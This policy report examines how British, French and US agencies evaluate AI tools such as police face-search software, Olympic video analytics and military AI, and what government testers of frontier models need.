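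The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's testing rules for high-impact systems still apply. Those rules can also be waived, but agencies must disclose the waivers publicly. Bowman's objection is therefore strongest for protections that exist only in the DHS directive, such as its ban on using AI for improper large-scale surveillance.

A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) lists an inspector general project, "DHS' Determination of U.S. Citizenship during Immigration Enforcement Operations", that may get closer to counting errors. Citizenship is documented, so auditors could sample people whom officers had scanned, look up their true status and compare it with the result on the officer's phone. It is unclear from the title whether they will do this, and they can do it only if ICE has kept a record of each search and what the officer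 did next.

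## Independent tests of police AI in Britain and France

Nobody has published a field test of ICE's face recognition app, but outside evaluations of British and French police AI are public. In Britain, the national measurement institute tested the software that all police forces use to search custody photos. In France, parliament allowed AI video surveillance for the 2024 Olympics on condition that a committee evaluate it. Both evaluations found serious weaknesses. British police chiefs corrected one weakness but reversed the correction a month later, and French lawmakers voted three times to extend the experiment.

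The British and French governments both had testers, but the testers lacked authority over the systems they tested. Testers need that authority, and people inconvenienced by a change must not be able to cancel the change by complaining.

### The test of the Police National Database

British police store about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. Officers search it about 25,000 times a month for faces from CCTV, phones and social media, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. In winter 2023, the Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the search software, made by Cognitec.

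The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how testers used photos of 401 volunteers to search for their faces among roughly 180,000 real custody photos, about 30,000 from each of six groups: Asian, Black and white women and men. The volunteers came mostly from agencies for actors and extras, and the under-18s were police cadets. In 3,513 searches, the set being searched also contained another photo of the volunteer, so failing to return it counted as a miss. In 3,914 searches, the testers had removed that photo, so any match was false.

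With no threshold, or minimum match score, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But it also returned somebody when the right person was absent, as one-to-many search always does without a threshold. The table shows the results at five threshold settings. The false positive rate is the share of searches for an absent person that returned at least one wrong face.

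| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

At a match threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. The exact ratios are uncertain. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so their true rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 15%, and the 0.04% rate for white volunteers seems to rest on a single false match. The gap between white volunteers and the others is still far too large to be chance.

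A false match harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect because they look like the unknown person in the CCTV picture.

The test probably overstates the software's accuracy. The real database is about 100 times larger than the test gallery, and a larger database produces more false matches. The volunteers' photos were also mostly sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while police often have a blurred still from a security camera. The laboratory did not test the officers who review the results, though, and they might catch some of the errors.

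The Home Office wrote that when a person was in the gallery, the software found them more than 99% of the time at the setting police used. The table shows rates that high only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between ethnic groups were large.

### A higher threshold that lasted a month

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an article by Wilding and Boffey based on internal documents, reports that police chiefs knew about the bias more than a year before the public did. The chiefs received the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered forces to raise the threshold to a level that greatly reduced the bias. It withdrew the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads".

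The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would mean 3,500 searches with a possible match instead of 14,000. According to the council's documents, forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit.

Some of the lost results probably contained the right person, but the fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many. If real police photos behaved like the volunteers' photos, even a threshold of 0.90 would have kept about 93% of the true matches found at 0.80. At most 14 searches in 100 returned the right person after the change, so at most about 15 did before it, and at least about 41 of the original 56 results contained only wrong people. On that assumption, most of the leads the forces complained about losing were false.

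The assumption may well be wrong, because blurred photos lower the scores of true matches, so the higher threshold could have removed many good leads. The council could have checked by taking 300 searches that gave a result at the old setting and none at the new one, and counting how many had led to a confirmed identification. A count of five would have meant the forces had lost very little, while 150 would have given them a strong case for a lower threshold or better software. Nothing in the published account suggests that anyone made this count before the council changed its mind.

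Officers notice a lost lead because their case stalls, but neither they nor the person who would have been harmed notices when a false match is avoided. False matches do take up some police time, as Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of face recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, pointed out to Wilding and Boffey. But spending a few minutes rejecting a wrong face looks like ordinary detective work, while a search that returns no matches looks like a fault in the tool.

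The reversal has a reasonable defence, since a trained operator and then an investigator must check every match, and officers must look for other evidence before they act. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but this is only weak evidence that the checks work, because nobody knows how many people police questioned after a wrong match. The software's false matches are also the hardest for a reviewer to reject, because by design they are the people who look most like the suspect.

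### What a pass mark would have changed

The laboratory measured the software and left the choice of threshold to others. Suppose that before the test, the Home Office had written a rule allowing police to use the software only at a setting where no group defined by ethnicity and sex has a false positive rate above 1% and the software still finds at least 90% of the people in the gallery.

The 0.80 setting would have failed because of the error rates for Asian and Black volunteers, and 0.85 would have failed because the rate for Black women was 1.2%. Only 0.90 would have passed, so the test result would have set the threshold. A force that wanted more leads would have had to ask the Home Office to change the rule and argue in public that a higher error rate for some groups was justified. It might have succeeded, but the rule would have prevented a quiet reversal. The second half of the rule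 would have protected the police from a setting so strict that the tool became useless.

One of the laboratory's criteria counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. With few volunteers, large differences can fail to reach significance, so a smaller test is easier to pass. The laboratory guarded against this by recruiting 401 people, but at a threshold of 0.85 it still found no significant difference between groups, although the false-match rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women. Limiting the highest plausible error rate for each group avoids this problem, because a smaller test leaves more uncertainty and is harder to pass.

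A rule also needs to be enforced by a body that does not lose leads because of it. The council set the threshold, but it represents the police forces that objected, and it gave way to them. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), might have taken a different view, but it did not know about the bias. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the office had learned of it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Elected police and crime commissioners, who oversee local forces, also objected, and two of them concluded in a statement from their association, the APCC, that police had used the technology without adequate safeguards.

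### How the Home Office responded

The Home Office published the test on 4 December 2025, about 15 months after police chiefs learned of the bias. It said that police had reissued their training and guidance to remind operators of the manual checks, and that the chiefs' council had updated its equality assessments. It also asked the police inspectorate to examine the issue with help from the Forensic Science Regulator, and expected the inspection to start before the end of March 2026. The inspectorate decides when to publish its findings.

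The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using, so outsiders cannot know which row of the table describes the searches police make today.

The most substantial response was a new algorithm, which the Home Office had already bought and planned to try out in early 2026. It is probably the one from the company Idemia that the laboratory tested for a planned national face matching service. According to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, Idemia's software found every person and returned no false matches for any group across a wide range of thresholds. If it does as well on real searches, police will no longer have to choose between leads and fairness. But the laboratory reused the volunteers' photos, so the test does not show how well the software can match poor CCTV images against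 a gallery of 19 million.

Police were using a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, which the company had since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec says the later versions reduced bias. Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men.

So the evaluation influenced what the government bought, but it had much less influence on how police used the software they already had. This is probably because forces lose no leads when the government buys software.

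### French software for spotting trouble on camera

France's experiment began with a law of 19 May 2023, which let police and transport operators run software on live images from security cameras and drones. They could use it only to protect large sporting, recreational and cultural events, until 31 March 2025. The software looks for eight kinds of situation, such as someone entering a forbidden area, and alerts a person watching the screens. It does not identify faces. Its usefulness is easy to see at the national railway company, SNCF, which has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to watch them.

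Parliament wrote an evaluation committee into the law. *Amendement n° CL201* (Belluco, Regol and colleagues, 2023) added a requirement to publish the evaluation online. Sandra Regol, one of the MPs who sponsored it, later sat on the committee. The committee visited the Olympic sites, interviewed operators and collected figures from the four users: the Paris police, SNCF, the Paris transport company RATP, and the city of Cannes. The table gives the main results from the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025).

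| Task | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a forbidden area | Mostly good | SNCF: 660 correct alerts, 233 false |
| Moving in the wrong direction | Mostly good | Paris police: 21 alerts at the Paralympics, none false |
| Crowd density | Mostly good | RATP: 305 correct alerts, 41 false |
| Sudden crowd movement | Uncertain | Too few alerts to judge |
| Abandoned objects | Uneven | SNCF: 206 correct alerts out of 629 |
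| Firearms | Uneven | Cannes only; the software mistook outstretched arms for guns |
| Fires | Very poor | Confused fires with car headlights and illuminated signs |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Very poor | In Cannes, mistook the pavement for a person |

Even correct alerts were often useless. During the Olympics SNCF received 270 alerts about abandoned objects. Of these, 102 were correct, but 81 of those were for cleaning equipment, and staff considered only the other 21 relevant. RATP had 1,569 correct alerts of all kinds and passed 14 on to its control centre. At the Cannes film festival the software raised 37,194 alarms, and none required anyone to go and look. A later alarm at the Cannes Christmas market sent police to the funfair, where they found a blunt sword won as a prize.

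The committee counted very few interventions that happened only because of the software. It attributed this partly to the extraordinary number of police at the Games, who would have noticed most incidents anyway. The software was most useful where officers were too few to watch an area but close enough to respond, as at the rowing venue in Vaires-sur-Marne, where they had to guard a large uninhabited island. The low count is therefore weak evidence about how useful the software would be on an ordinary day, though it is good evidence that the software did little for the event parliament had authorised it to protect. Dumortier (2026), in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO*, reports that members of parliament reached the same conclusion.

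### A committee that could ask but not order

The committee could not calculate how often the software missed something. It repeatedly asked users to check a sample of the video themselves, but only some did, and only occasionally. It would also have liked staff to leave bags unattended, simulate fires and walk into forbidden areas to see whether the software detected these events. The Paris police did not test for misses and kept no statistics during the Olympics, saying officers were not yet familiar enough with the tool.

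One episode suggests that lack of time was only part of the reason. At Vaires-sur-Marne the software had detected two police patrols entering the area it monitored. Committee members asked whether it had missed any others, but nobody had checked. The police then checked at the committee's request and found that there had been only those two. Two patrols are very little evidence about the miss rate, but the check shows how easily the police could have collected such evidence throughout the Games.

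One half of the committee consisted of independent members, including lawmakers, academics and a judge, and the other half represented the services using the software. Laurent Nuñez, then the head of the Paris police, sat in the second half. On 25 September 2024, months before the committee finished, he told MPs that he strongly favoured renewing the experiment and would push for it. Users belong in an evaluation because they know the work, and both halves approved the critical findings on performance. But Nuñez, the user most openly committed to renewal, also ran the service that had not tested for misses.

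The committee treated whether to drop the system, extend it or make it permanent as a political question outside its remit. That is appropriate for unelected experts, but parliament had not decided beforehand what results would justify each choice.

### Three votes to extend

Lawmakers first tried to extend the experiment through a bill on transport security. The Constitutional Council struck down the extension on 24 April 2025 because it had not even an indirect link with the original bill. La Quadrature du Net (2025), which campaigns against the technology, recounts the decision in a submission on a later law. The objection was procedural and did not concern how well the software worked.

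The second attempt was in the bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in France. An opposition amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, would have ended the experiment, but lawmakers extended it until the end of 2027. In 2026, when Nuñez was interior minister, lawmakers passed a public order law known as RIPOST. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), it continues the experiment until 2030 and lets police use the software around buildings at particular risk of terrorism or serious violence, even when no event is taking place. Each authorisation can last three months and be renewed for as long as the threat persists.

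A report by the Sénat, the upper house, gives the fullest argument for continuing. It considers the results too limited to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and favours an extension, partly because all four users praised the technology and the committee had found that the experiment did not violate civil liberties. Supporters could also point out that the Olympics were an odd place to test software designed to make up for a shortage of police.

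This is a fair argument for more testing but a weaker one for more use, since a longer experiment will leave the same question open in 2030 if nobody checks for misses. La Quadrature du Net does not know whether the committee will continue. Praise from users also provides little evidence about misses. The civil liberties finding covered use at particular events, while the new law allows something closer to permanent surveillance.

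Without a pass mark, an inconclusive result leads to an extension by default. In the 2023 law, Parliament could have required permission for a task to lapse if fewer than half of its alerts were correct. On SNCF's figures, permission to detect abandoned objects would have lapsed, because only 33% of those alerts were correct, while permission to detect intruders would have continued, with 74% correct. Lawmakers could still have extended the experiment, but only for the tasks that met the pass mark.

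A Senate bill tabled on 12 May 2026 would nonetheless make the technology generally available. Its sponsors list fires and people on the ground among the events it could detect, according to the Sénat. The software had its worst results on those two tasks. It may have improved since 2024, but the sponsors could have asked for proof first.

### Where results did change practice

Evaluation worked better in France when the people who saw the errors could also change the settings. After the film festival, Cannes police chose fixed cameras mounted lower down, and the supplier, Videtics, adjusted its software and raised the alert threshold. By the Christmas market there were fewer false alarms, and the software detected soldiers' rifles, whereas at the festival it had missed some police officers' guns. The improvement was incomplete, because a higher threshold also makes the software miss some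 genuine events, and nobody counted them.

The Paris police tried using the software to detect falls while setting up the system, but gave up because it confused people with objects of similar size. Wintics, which supplies the Paris police, SNCF and RATP, chose not to offer firearm detection because it thought its software was not good enough. SNCF did not use the software in stations where no guard could arrive in time to act on an alert.

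In all these cases the errors made the users' work harder. A false alarm in Cannes interrupted a police officer, so the police wanted fewer of them. RATP went further and set the speed that counts as a crowd movement so high that it received no such alerts during the Olympics. British forces, by contrast, were losing leads to a strict threshold and got it lowered. Both groups moved the threshold in the direction that made their own work easier. A pass mark matters most when the users' choice of threshold also shifts errors onto other people.

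British police get more feedback from live face recognition, which scans passers-by and compares them with a watchlist, than from searches of custody photos. At a threshold of 0.6, which some forces use, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, according to POST, the British parliament's science and technology office. Officers can usually tell within minutes that an alert is wrong, because the person is standing in front of them. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist whom the system misidentified, says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. He is suing the force. People whom police investigate because of a false match in a custody photo search may never learn the reason.

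## The argument for adopting first and testing in use

French senators wanted to extend the camera experiment partly because its first results were too limited to be conclusive. Senior American defence officials go further and argue that an agency should adopt AI quickly and fix problems as they appear. In his January 2026 strategy for the Department of War, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Two months earlier he had told defence executives that he wanted to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth presses defense execs to move faster in speech* (2025). In other words, he would accept a greater risk that purchases cost too much or disappoint in order to reduce the risk that troops fail or die because they lack what they need.

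Some independent researchers agree. In *Time to Accept Risk in Defense Acquisitions*, Dumbacher, Horowitz and Kahn argue that the Pentagon's buying rules suit a time when the United States had an uncontested technological lead. They say the main dangers then were overspending and adopting technology faster than the services could absorb it, but the greater danger now is falling behind.

The case for adopting first depends on four claims: rivals gain when agencies delay, agencies learn more from using a system than from testing it in a laboratory, waiting does more harm than making mistakes, and users will notice mistakes in time to correct them.

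### Rivals gain from delay

Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". A guest in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* worried that American companies would make the breakthroughs while their government lagged in using them, and that China might make them later but adopt them faster. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) argues that the United States could plausibly stay ahead by learning faster and more quickly replacing whatever does not work. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns against waiting for an emergency such as a war with China, which would remove most bureaucratic obstacles but might come too late, because large-scale adoption of AI tools is complex however urgent the need.

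The objection is that an army gains from a new system only if the system works. Participants in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* pointed out that the strategy implicitly assumes technological leadership will turn into military advantage. Iraq's police quickly adopted the ADE 651 bomb detector and were no safer. Defenders of fast adoption can reply that the ADE 651 was a fraud, while most commercial AI does something useful, and that even a mediocre system gives staff practice they will need later. That reply is fair when staff know the tool's weaknesses.

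### Whether testing causes the delay

Even if delay is dangerous, that is a reason to test less only if testing causes much of the delay. Hegseth seems to think it does. In a January speech reported in Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he listed testing beside data sharing, network authorisation and contracting, and said that barriers in these areas "are now treated as operational risks". He may have meant that testing faces barriers or that testing is itself a barrier, and his written strategy has the same ambiguity. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* supports both readings. It promises more test equipment, ranges and people, but also less oversight, with fewer "bureaucratic test managers" and more testers. Reducing oversight, like cutting DOT&E, works only if the armed services report their own failures.

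A December 2025 GAO study of DOD's testing policies supports a different remedy. Major weapons programmes were expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first usable version, up from 10 in 2019. Programmes often blame delays on problems found in tests, but the auditors compared testing to a "canary in the coal mine". A failed test usually reveals that managers had planned the programme on optimistic assumptions.

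GAO compared DOD's policies with the methods of leading companies, which build and test a product in short cycles. It looked for four practices:

- testers help to plan the purchase;
- they test repeatedly while the design can still change;
- they use a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the product;
- users give their views throughout.

DOD's policies included some of this for software and urgent purchases but little of it for the purchasing routes that receive most of the money. Officials at nearly half the programmes GAO asked had not sought testers' advice when planning the purchase. Leaving testers out caused delays in some cases. Air Force testers said it had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation to get a contractor's data and models afterwards.

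DOD agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five. The Navy rejected the remaining one, which would have required test plans to include agreements on how users give feedback, saying its policy already required programmes to work with fleet operators. The Navy and the Pentagon's research and engineering office also thought GAO was unfairly blaming testing for delays, and GAO clarified that several factors combine to cause them.

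The study is weaker evidence on how much time early testing would save. GAO examined written policies and eight weapons programmes, and it declined DOD's request to estimate the costs and savings of its recommendations. Companies that can sell an unfinished product and improve it later also have an easier task than the builders of an aircraft carrier. AI software is closer to what those companies make, so the lesson should apply better to AI than to ships.

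Security checks may delay AI more than accuracy tests do. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a Navy officer, reports that all three military departments routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software for their networks, too long to meet the 30-day rule for new models. The services also repeat each other's work. If the Air Force certified a model that predicts engine failures, the Navy would not have to read the results before testing a similar use on ships. A shared standard of evidence would save time without removing any necessary test.

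### Use teaches more than laboratory tests

Laboratory tests cannot reproduce all the conditions of real use. TSA needed months of use at airports to learn how poorly its explosives-detection portals worked in dirt and humidity. The best evidence for learning through use now comes from the war in Ukraine.

Ukrainian developers retrained publicly available AI models on data from the front and put them on drones, according to a study by Kateryna Bondar for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), summarised by Breaking Defense (2025). Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, wrote that the odds of hitting a target rose three- or fourfold, and that one or two drones could often do what had taken eight or nine. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that the distance at which drones could recognise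 a target grew from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat. Developers train their models on frontline footage, of which Ukraine produces an estimated two million hours, according to an interview with the analyst Samuel Bendett in International Policy Digest.

Bondar's two figures do not quite match. If a hit used to take 8.5 drones on average, each drone had about a 12% chance of success. Multiplying that by 3.5 gives 41%, or about 2.4 drones per hit, so "one or two" probably describes the better missions. Crews may also have used the new drones on easier targets. Even so, a gain half that size would matter a lot to an army short of drones.

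Other evidence from the same war is less encouraging. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reported that both sides had trouble using machine-learning drones at the front in 2024 and early 2025, and turned to drones that a pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable. Footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 lock onto an armoured vehicle, then swerve into a pile of debris at the last moment. Bendett also said that early AI autonomy adapts poorly to fast-changing conditions.

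Defenders of speed can fairly answer that the armies were learning in use, since they tried the technology, saw it fail and switched to something else. They could do this because a drone's flight is short, its camera usually records what it hit, and a crew that misses wants a better drone. Users get no such signal when a chatbot leaves a crucial page out of a summary. Even drone footage is incomplete evidence, because it shows whether a drone hit the object it chose but doesn't reliably show which targets its software failed to recognise.

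*Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article from the US Army War College, argues that American buyers care too much about accuracy and reliability. It recommends judging weapons partly by "cost per effect" and by how quickly new versions reach the field. If a drone costs $1,000, Bondar's figures imply that the cost of a hit fell from about $8,500 to $2,400. Cost per effect is a good way to choose between weapons, but a buyer cannot calculate it without counting hits, and an army that counted them would be evaluating its drones at the front.

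### Waiting does more harm than error

Hegseth told defence executives that an "85 percent solution" in soldiers' hands today is far better than a perfect one that never arrives. Dumbacher and colleagues agree, and attribute the F-35 fighter's production and software problems to the Pentagon's pursuit of perfection.

But somebody has to measure a system to know whether it is an 85% solution or a 40% one. The buyer also needs to know which 15% is missing, because a target recogniser that fails only in fog is easier to use safely than one that fails at random. Buying without this knowledge can raise operational risk, the opposite of what Hegseth wants. Dumbacher and colleagues themselves warn that the reforms will fail if they undermine the tests of whether new weapons work.

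Whether testing first is worse than adopting first depends on how long a bad system stays in use. Suppose a new system has a chance *q* of doing more harm than good. A good system brings a benefit *W* each week, and a bad one does net harm *H* each week. A reliable test takes *t* weeks, and without a test the agency needs *D* weeks to discover that a system is bad and drop it. Testing first loses an average benefit of (1 − *q*)*Wt*, while adopting first causes an average harm of *qHD*. If a fifth of systems are bad and a test takes six weeks, adopting first is better when *D* is less than 24*W*/*H*.

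| Weekly harm of a bad system compared with weekly benefit of a good one | Adopting first is better if the agency drops a bad system within |
|---|---|
| Half as large | 48 weeks |
| Equal | 24 weeks |
| 5 times as large | about 5 weeks |
| 20 times as large | about 1 week |

These numbers are invented, but they show why the same policy can be sensible for software that drafts memos and reckless for software that proposes targets. They also support the best version of the case for speed, which is to use a system while testing it. An office that starts using a system on the day it starts a six-week test will discover a bad one within six weeks. That is better than waiting for the result unless the harm is more than four times the benefit. It requires as many testers as testing first, so this argument gives no reason to cut them.

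Courtney proposes something similar, with three levels of checking. Chatbots and administrative tools would get a 72-hour automated check. Tools for work such as logistics and intelligence analysis would get a 15-day review if another service had already certified them. Weapons and targeting systems would go through the full process. This would give the services much of the speed Hegseth wants, although Courtney does not estimate the cost. The proposal also puts software that summarises documents at the lowest level, even though an omission may be hard to see and, if the document matters, harmful.

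### Users will notice errors and officials will correct them

The case for adopting first is strong if *D* is short. Hegseth's strategy assumes it will be. It promises to put AI in operators' hands, gather feedback "within days not years" and improve the software faster than an enemy can adapt. But TSA ran its behaviour detection programme nationally for about ten years and ended it without ever having shown that it worked.

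Feedback shortens *D* only if someone sees the error and reports it, and the report reaches an official who can change the system and wants to. FEMA's staff noticed their damage-assessment model's errors but did not record them, and British police chiefs had precise error rates for their face search software but gave way to forces that wanted more leads.

Even willing users report too few errors to show how well a tool works. Suppose staff use a tool 10,000 times a month and it gives a wrong answer 2% of the time, or 200 times. If users notice one error in ten and report one in five of those, the office gets four reports. An update that doubled the error rate would raise this to eight. Even if the tool hadn't changed, chance would produce eight or more reports in about one month in 20, so a manager could easily dismiss the increase. Four reports in 10,000 uses also suggest an error rate of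 0.04%, a fiftieth of the true rate.

If staff instead checked 500 randomly chosen answers a month, they would find about ten errors before the update and 20 after it. If the error rate had not changed, they would find 20 or more in fewer than one month in 200. A small random check is therefore much more informative than a large number of users, provided the checkers can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

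Defenders of fast adoption can reply that agencies are free to build such checks into everyday use, as TSA did when it began inserting pictures of weapons into its X-ray images. This is the best reply available, but it means that agencies have to organise and pay for early feedback, which does not come automatically with use.

DOD currently does little to organise testing in use. Courtney notes that the monthly reports Hegseth ordered focus on new capabilities rather than older systems whose performance is declining, and recommends automatic monitoring and quarterly joint test reviews.

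In war, feedback can also arrive too late. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command used Claude through the Maven platform to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. Feedback that took a day would have come after the software had proposed all of them, though it could still improve the next campaign. Human planners make mistakes too, and the software may make fewer, but DOD has not published an error rate for either.

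Armed forces sometimes adopt AI before they have settled how to use it. India deployed Akashteer, an air-defence system that uses AI, in 2024, before the procedures for using it were complete. According to Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline*, this gave India a short-term advantage, but its military doctrine lagged behind the technology. Operators without settled procedures may disagree about what counts as a mistake, which would make their reports harder to use.

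### What DOD's software rules require after a purchase

If DOD meant to rely on correcting systems in use, its purchasing rules would specify when a model with declining performance needs attention. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, checked whether the rules do this for the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's preferred route for buying software.

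They invented two programmes and followed each through the documents required in the planning phase. One was an AI system that combines imagery, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The other was conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. Both programmes faced the same rules, so any gap in the guidance that appeared only for the first was likely to be specific to AI. They rated the guidance on each of five subjects as explicit, partial or absent. The table gives the ratings for the targeting system.

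| Subject | Rating | What the core rules leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | AI-specific criteria, which are in separate CDAO guidance |
| Data and data rights | Partial | The origin, labelling quality and versions of training data |
| Security and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, model and settings |
| Monitoring and updates | Partial | How far performance may fall before retraining or a new approval |
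| Human oversight | Partial | A required plan for how people supervise and override the system |

The same rules were generally adequate for the flight planner, because its logic is fixed and ordinary checks on data and software versions keep it reliable. The targeting model, however, can get worse when the battlefield changes, even if nobody alters its code. A programme could follow every rule without ever deciding how much decline is too much. If the model then recommended a wrong target, investigators without a record of the release might be unable to tell whether the cause was poor training data, sabotage or the model itself.

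The study is based on documents and does not measure practice. One of the two researchers, who has worked in defence acquisition, assigned all the ratings, so another reader might have scored some subjects differently. Programmes can also do more than the rules require, as Maven's officials did when they began adding performance requirements. Lugo and Davis recommend a special branch of the pathway for AI, with mandatory content for each planning document.

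### Three other explanations for the gap

Many of the cases so far suggest that incentives lead agencies to adopt AI faster than they build the capacity to evaluate it. Officials get credit for new systems, while the systems' errors often harm other people or go unnoticed. Three other causes could produce the same gap.

The first argument is that methods for testing AI are immature. This is partly true of generative AI, which DOT&E left out of its testing manual for that reason. Courtney adds that each service decides for itself how much evidence is enough. But Lugo and Davis found that DOD's guidance covered testing better than any other subject. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* asks CDAO to expand its existing tests, set standard safety thresholds and build a shared store of benchmarks. These tasks are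 mostly organisational rather than scientific. Face recognition has had good test methods for decades, yet ICE has not published a field test of Mobile Fortify. TSA also bought portals without finishing tests it already knew how to run, which immature methods cannot explain.

A shortage of experts is a stronger explanation. Test officials from several military departments told GAO that they struggle to recruit and keep people with digital skills because private companies pay more. In response, the Army's test command planned to use incentives and faster hiring. The complaint is believable, though GAO gave no salary figures and officials have an interest in higher pay.

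Money alone should not stop DOD from hiring testers. Even at twice the pay assumed earlier, the ten people who could test every new model on GenAI.mil would cost about 0.6% of the ceiling on the 2025 agreements with AI companies. Pay rules could still make hiring difficult, but Hegseth has ordered the whole department to use special hiring and pay powers for AI roles, and managers could use those powers to hire testers. A later strategy for warships and Marine Corps units aims to double the number of qualified data and AI engineers by the end of fiscal year 2029, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

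DOD caused some of the shortage itself. It dismissed experienced staff from DOT&E, and officials attributed the Responsible AI Division's seven empty posts to restructuring rather than a lack of candidates. Smaller buyers such as FEMA and VA probably suffer more from a real lack of experts, since they have fewer people to move between projects.

The Trump administration has probably widened the gap between adoption and evaluation rather than created it. It cut DOT&E and introduced the 30-day rule, but the Biden administration also wanted speed. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the president's memorandum on AI at the National War College (Sullivan, 2024, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*). The Japan Times (2024) quoted him as saying that the United States had to be "faster in deploying AI in our national security enterprise than America's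 rivals". The memorandum told agencies to deploy the most powerful systems quickly but safely, and it came with a framework of safeguards. DOD still missed its own deadlines for AI policy throughout the Biden years, and police in Britain and France also neglected to count errors.

Several of these causes can operate at once, so the useful question is how much each contributes. The table lists evidence that would favour each one.

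| Explanation | What the evidence would show |
|---|---|
| Immature methods | Agencies test face recognition and object detection well, and neglect only newer kinds of AI |
| Scarce experts | Agencies advertise posts for testers at competitive pay and cannot fill them |
| One government's policy | The share of AI systems with a current test fell only after January 2025, and did not fall in other countries |
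| Incentives | With the same staff and methods, an agency tests tools whose errors hurt its own work and neglects tools whose errors hurt others |

TSA comes close to the pattern in the last row, since it measured how often X-ray screeners missed weapons but not whether behaviour detection worked. The comparison is imperfect because X-ray screening is much easier to test. An experiment would be more convincing. OMB could choose some AI contracts at random, let agencies renew them only with a recent test result, and leave the rest under the present rules. If the first group soon had many more tests, with no change in pay or methods, incentives would be the most likely cause. If agencies tried to test and failed, records of the attempts would show whether they lacked people or methods.

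## Government testing of frontier AI models

The agencies described so far bought AI for their own use, and some failed to check it. Governments have also begun to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which companies sell to the public. Officials fear that such a model could help someone break into a power company's network or make a chemical weapon. In June 2026 the US government forced one company to withdraw two models and asked another to hold back a third. Its agencies' poor record with chatbots and face recognition gives some reason to doubt that it could judge those models well.

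### What a tester needs

A government needs access to a model before its release, because a test that starts on release day may find a dangerous capability that thousands of people can already use. Ideally the testers get one version with the company's safeguards and one without, so they can measure how hard the safeguards are to bypass and what an attacker would gain by bypassing them. Anthropic sells a similar pair, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and only selected organisations may use it.

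Testers also need to be skilled at elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. A model may fail a hacking task when someone asks it once in plain words, yet succeed with better instructions, the right software tools or more attempts. If it succeeds in 5% of attempts, a single attempt would miss the ability 19 times out of 20, while 60 attempts would reveal it about 95% of the time. An attacker has time for 60 attempts, so a hurried tester can mistake a dangerous model for a safe one.

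Repeated testing takes computing power, and sensitive tests need secure computers. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that a US testing centre able to deal with the gravest risks would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. A tester without that budget can borrow computing power from the company it is checking. Anthropic, for example, has offered the US government "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research. Such loans are useful, but the company can withdraw them.

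Some of the knowledge needed to test frontier AI models is secret. Intelligence services know which techniques hostile states use and which systems they could attack, but cannot share this with outside laboratories. Keeping test questions secret also ensures that no model has seen the answers in training.

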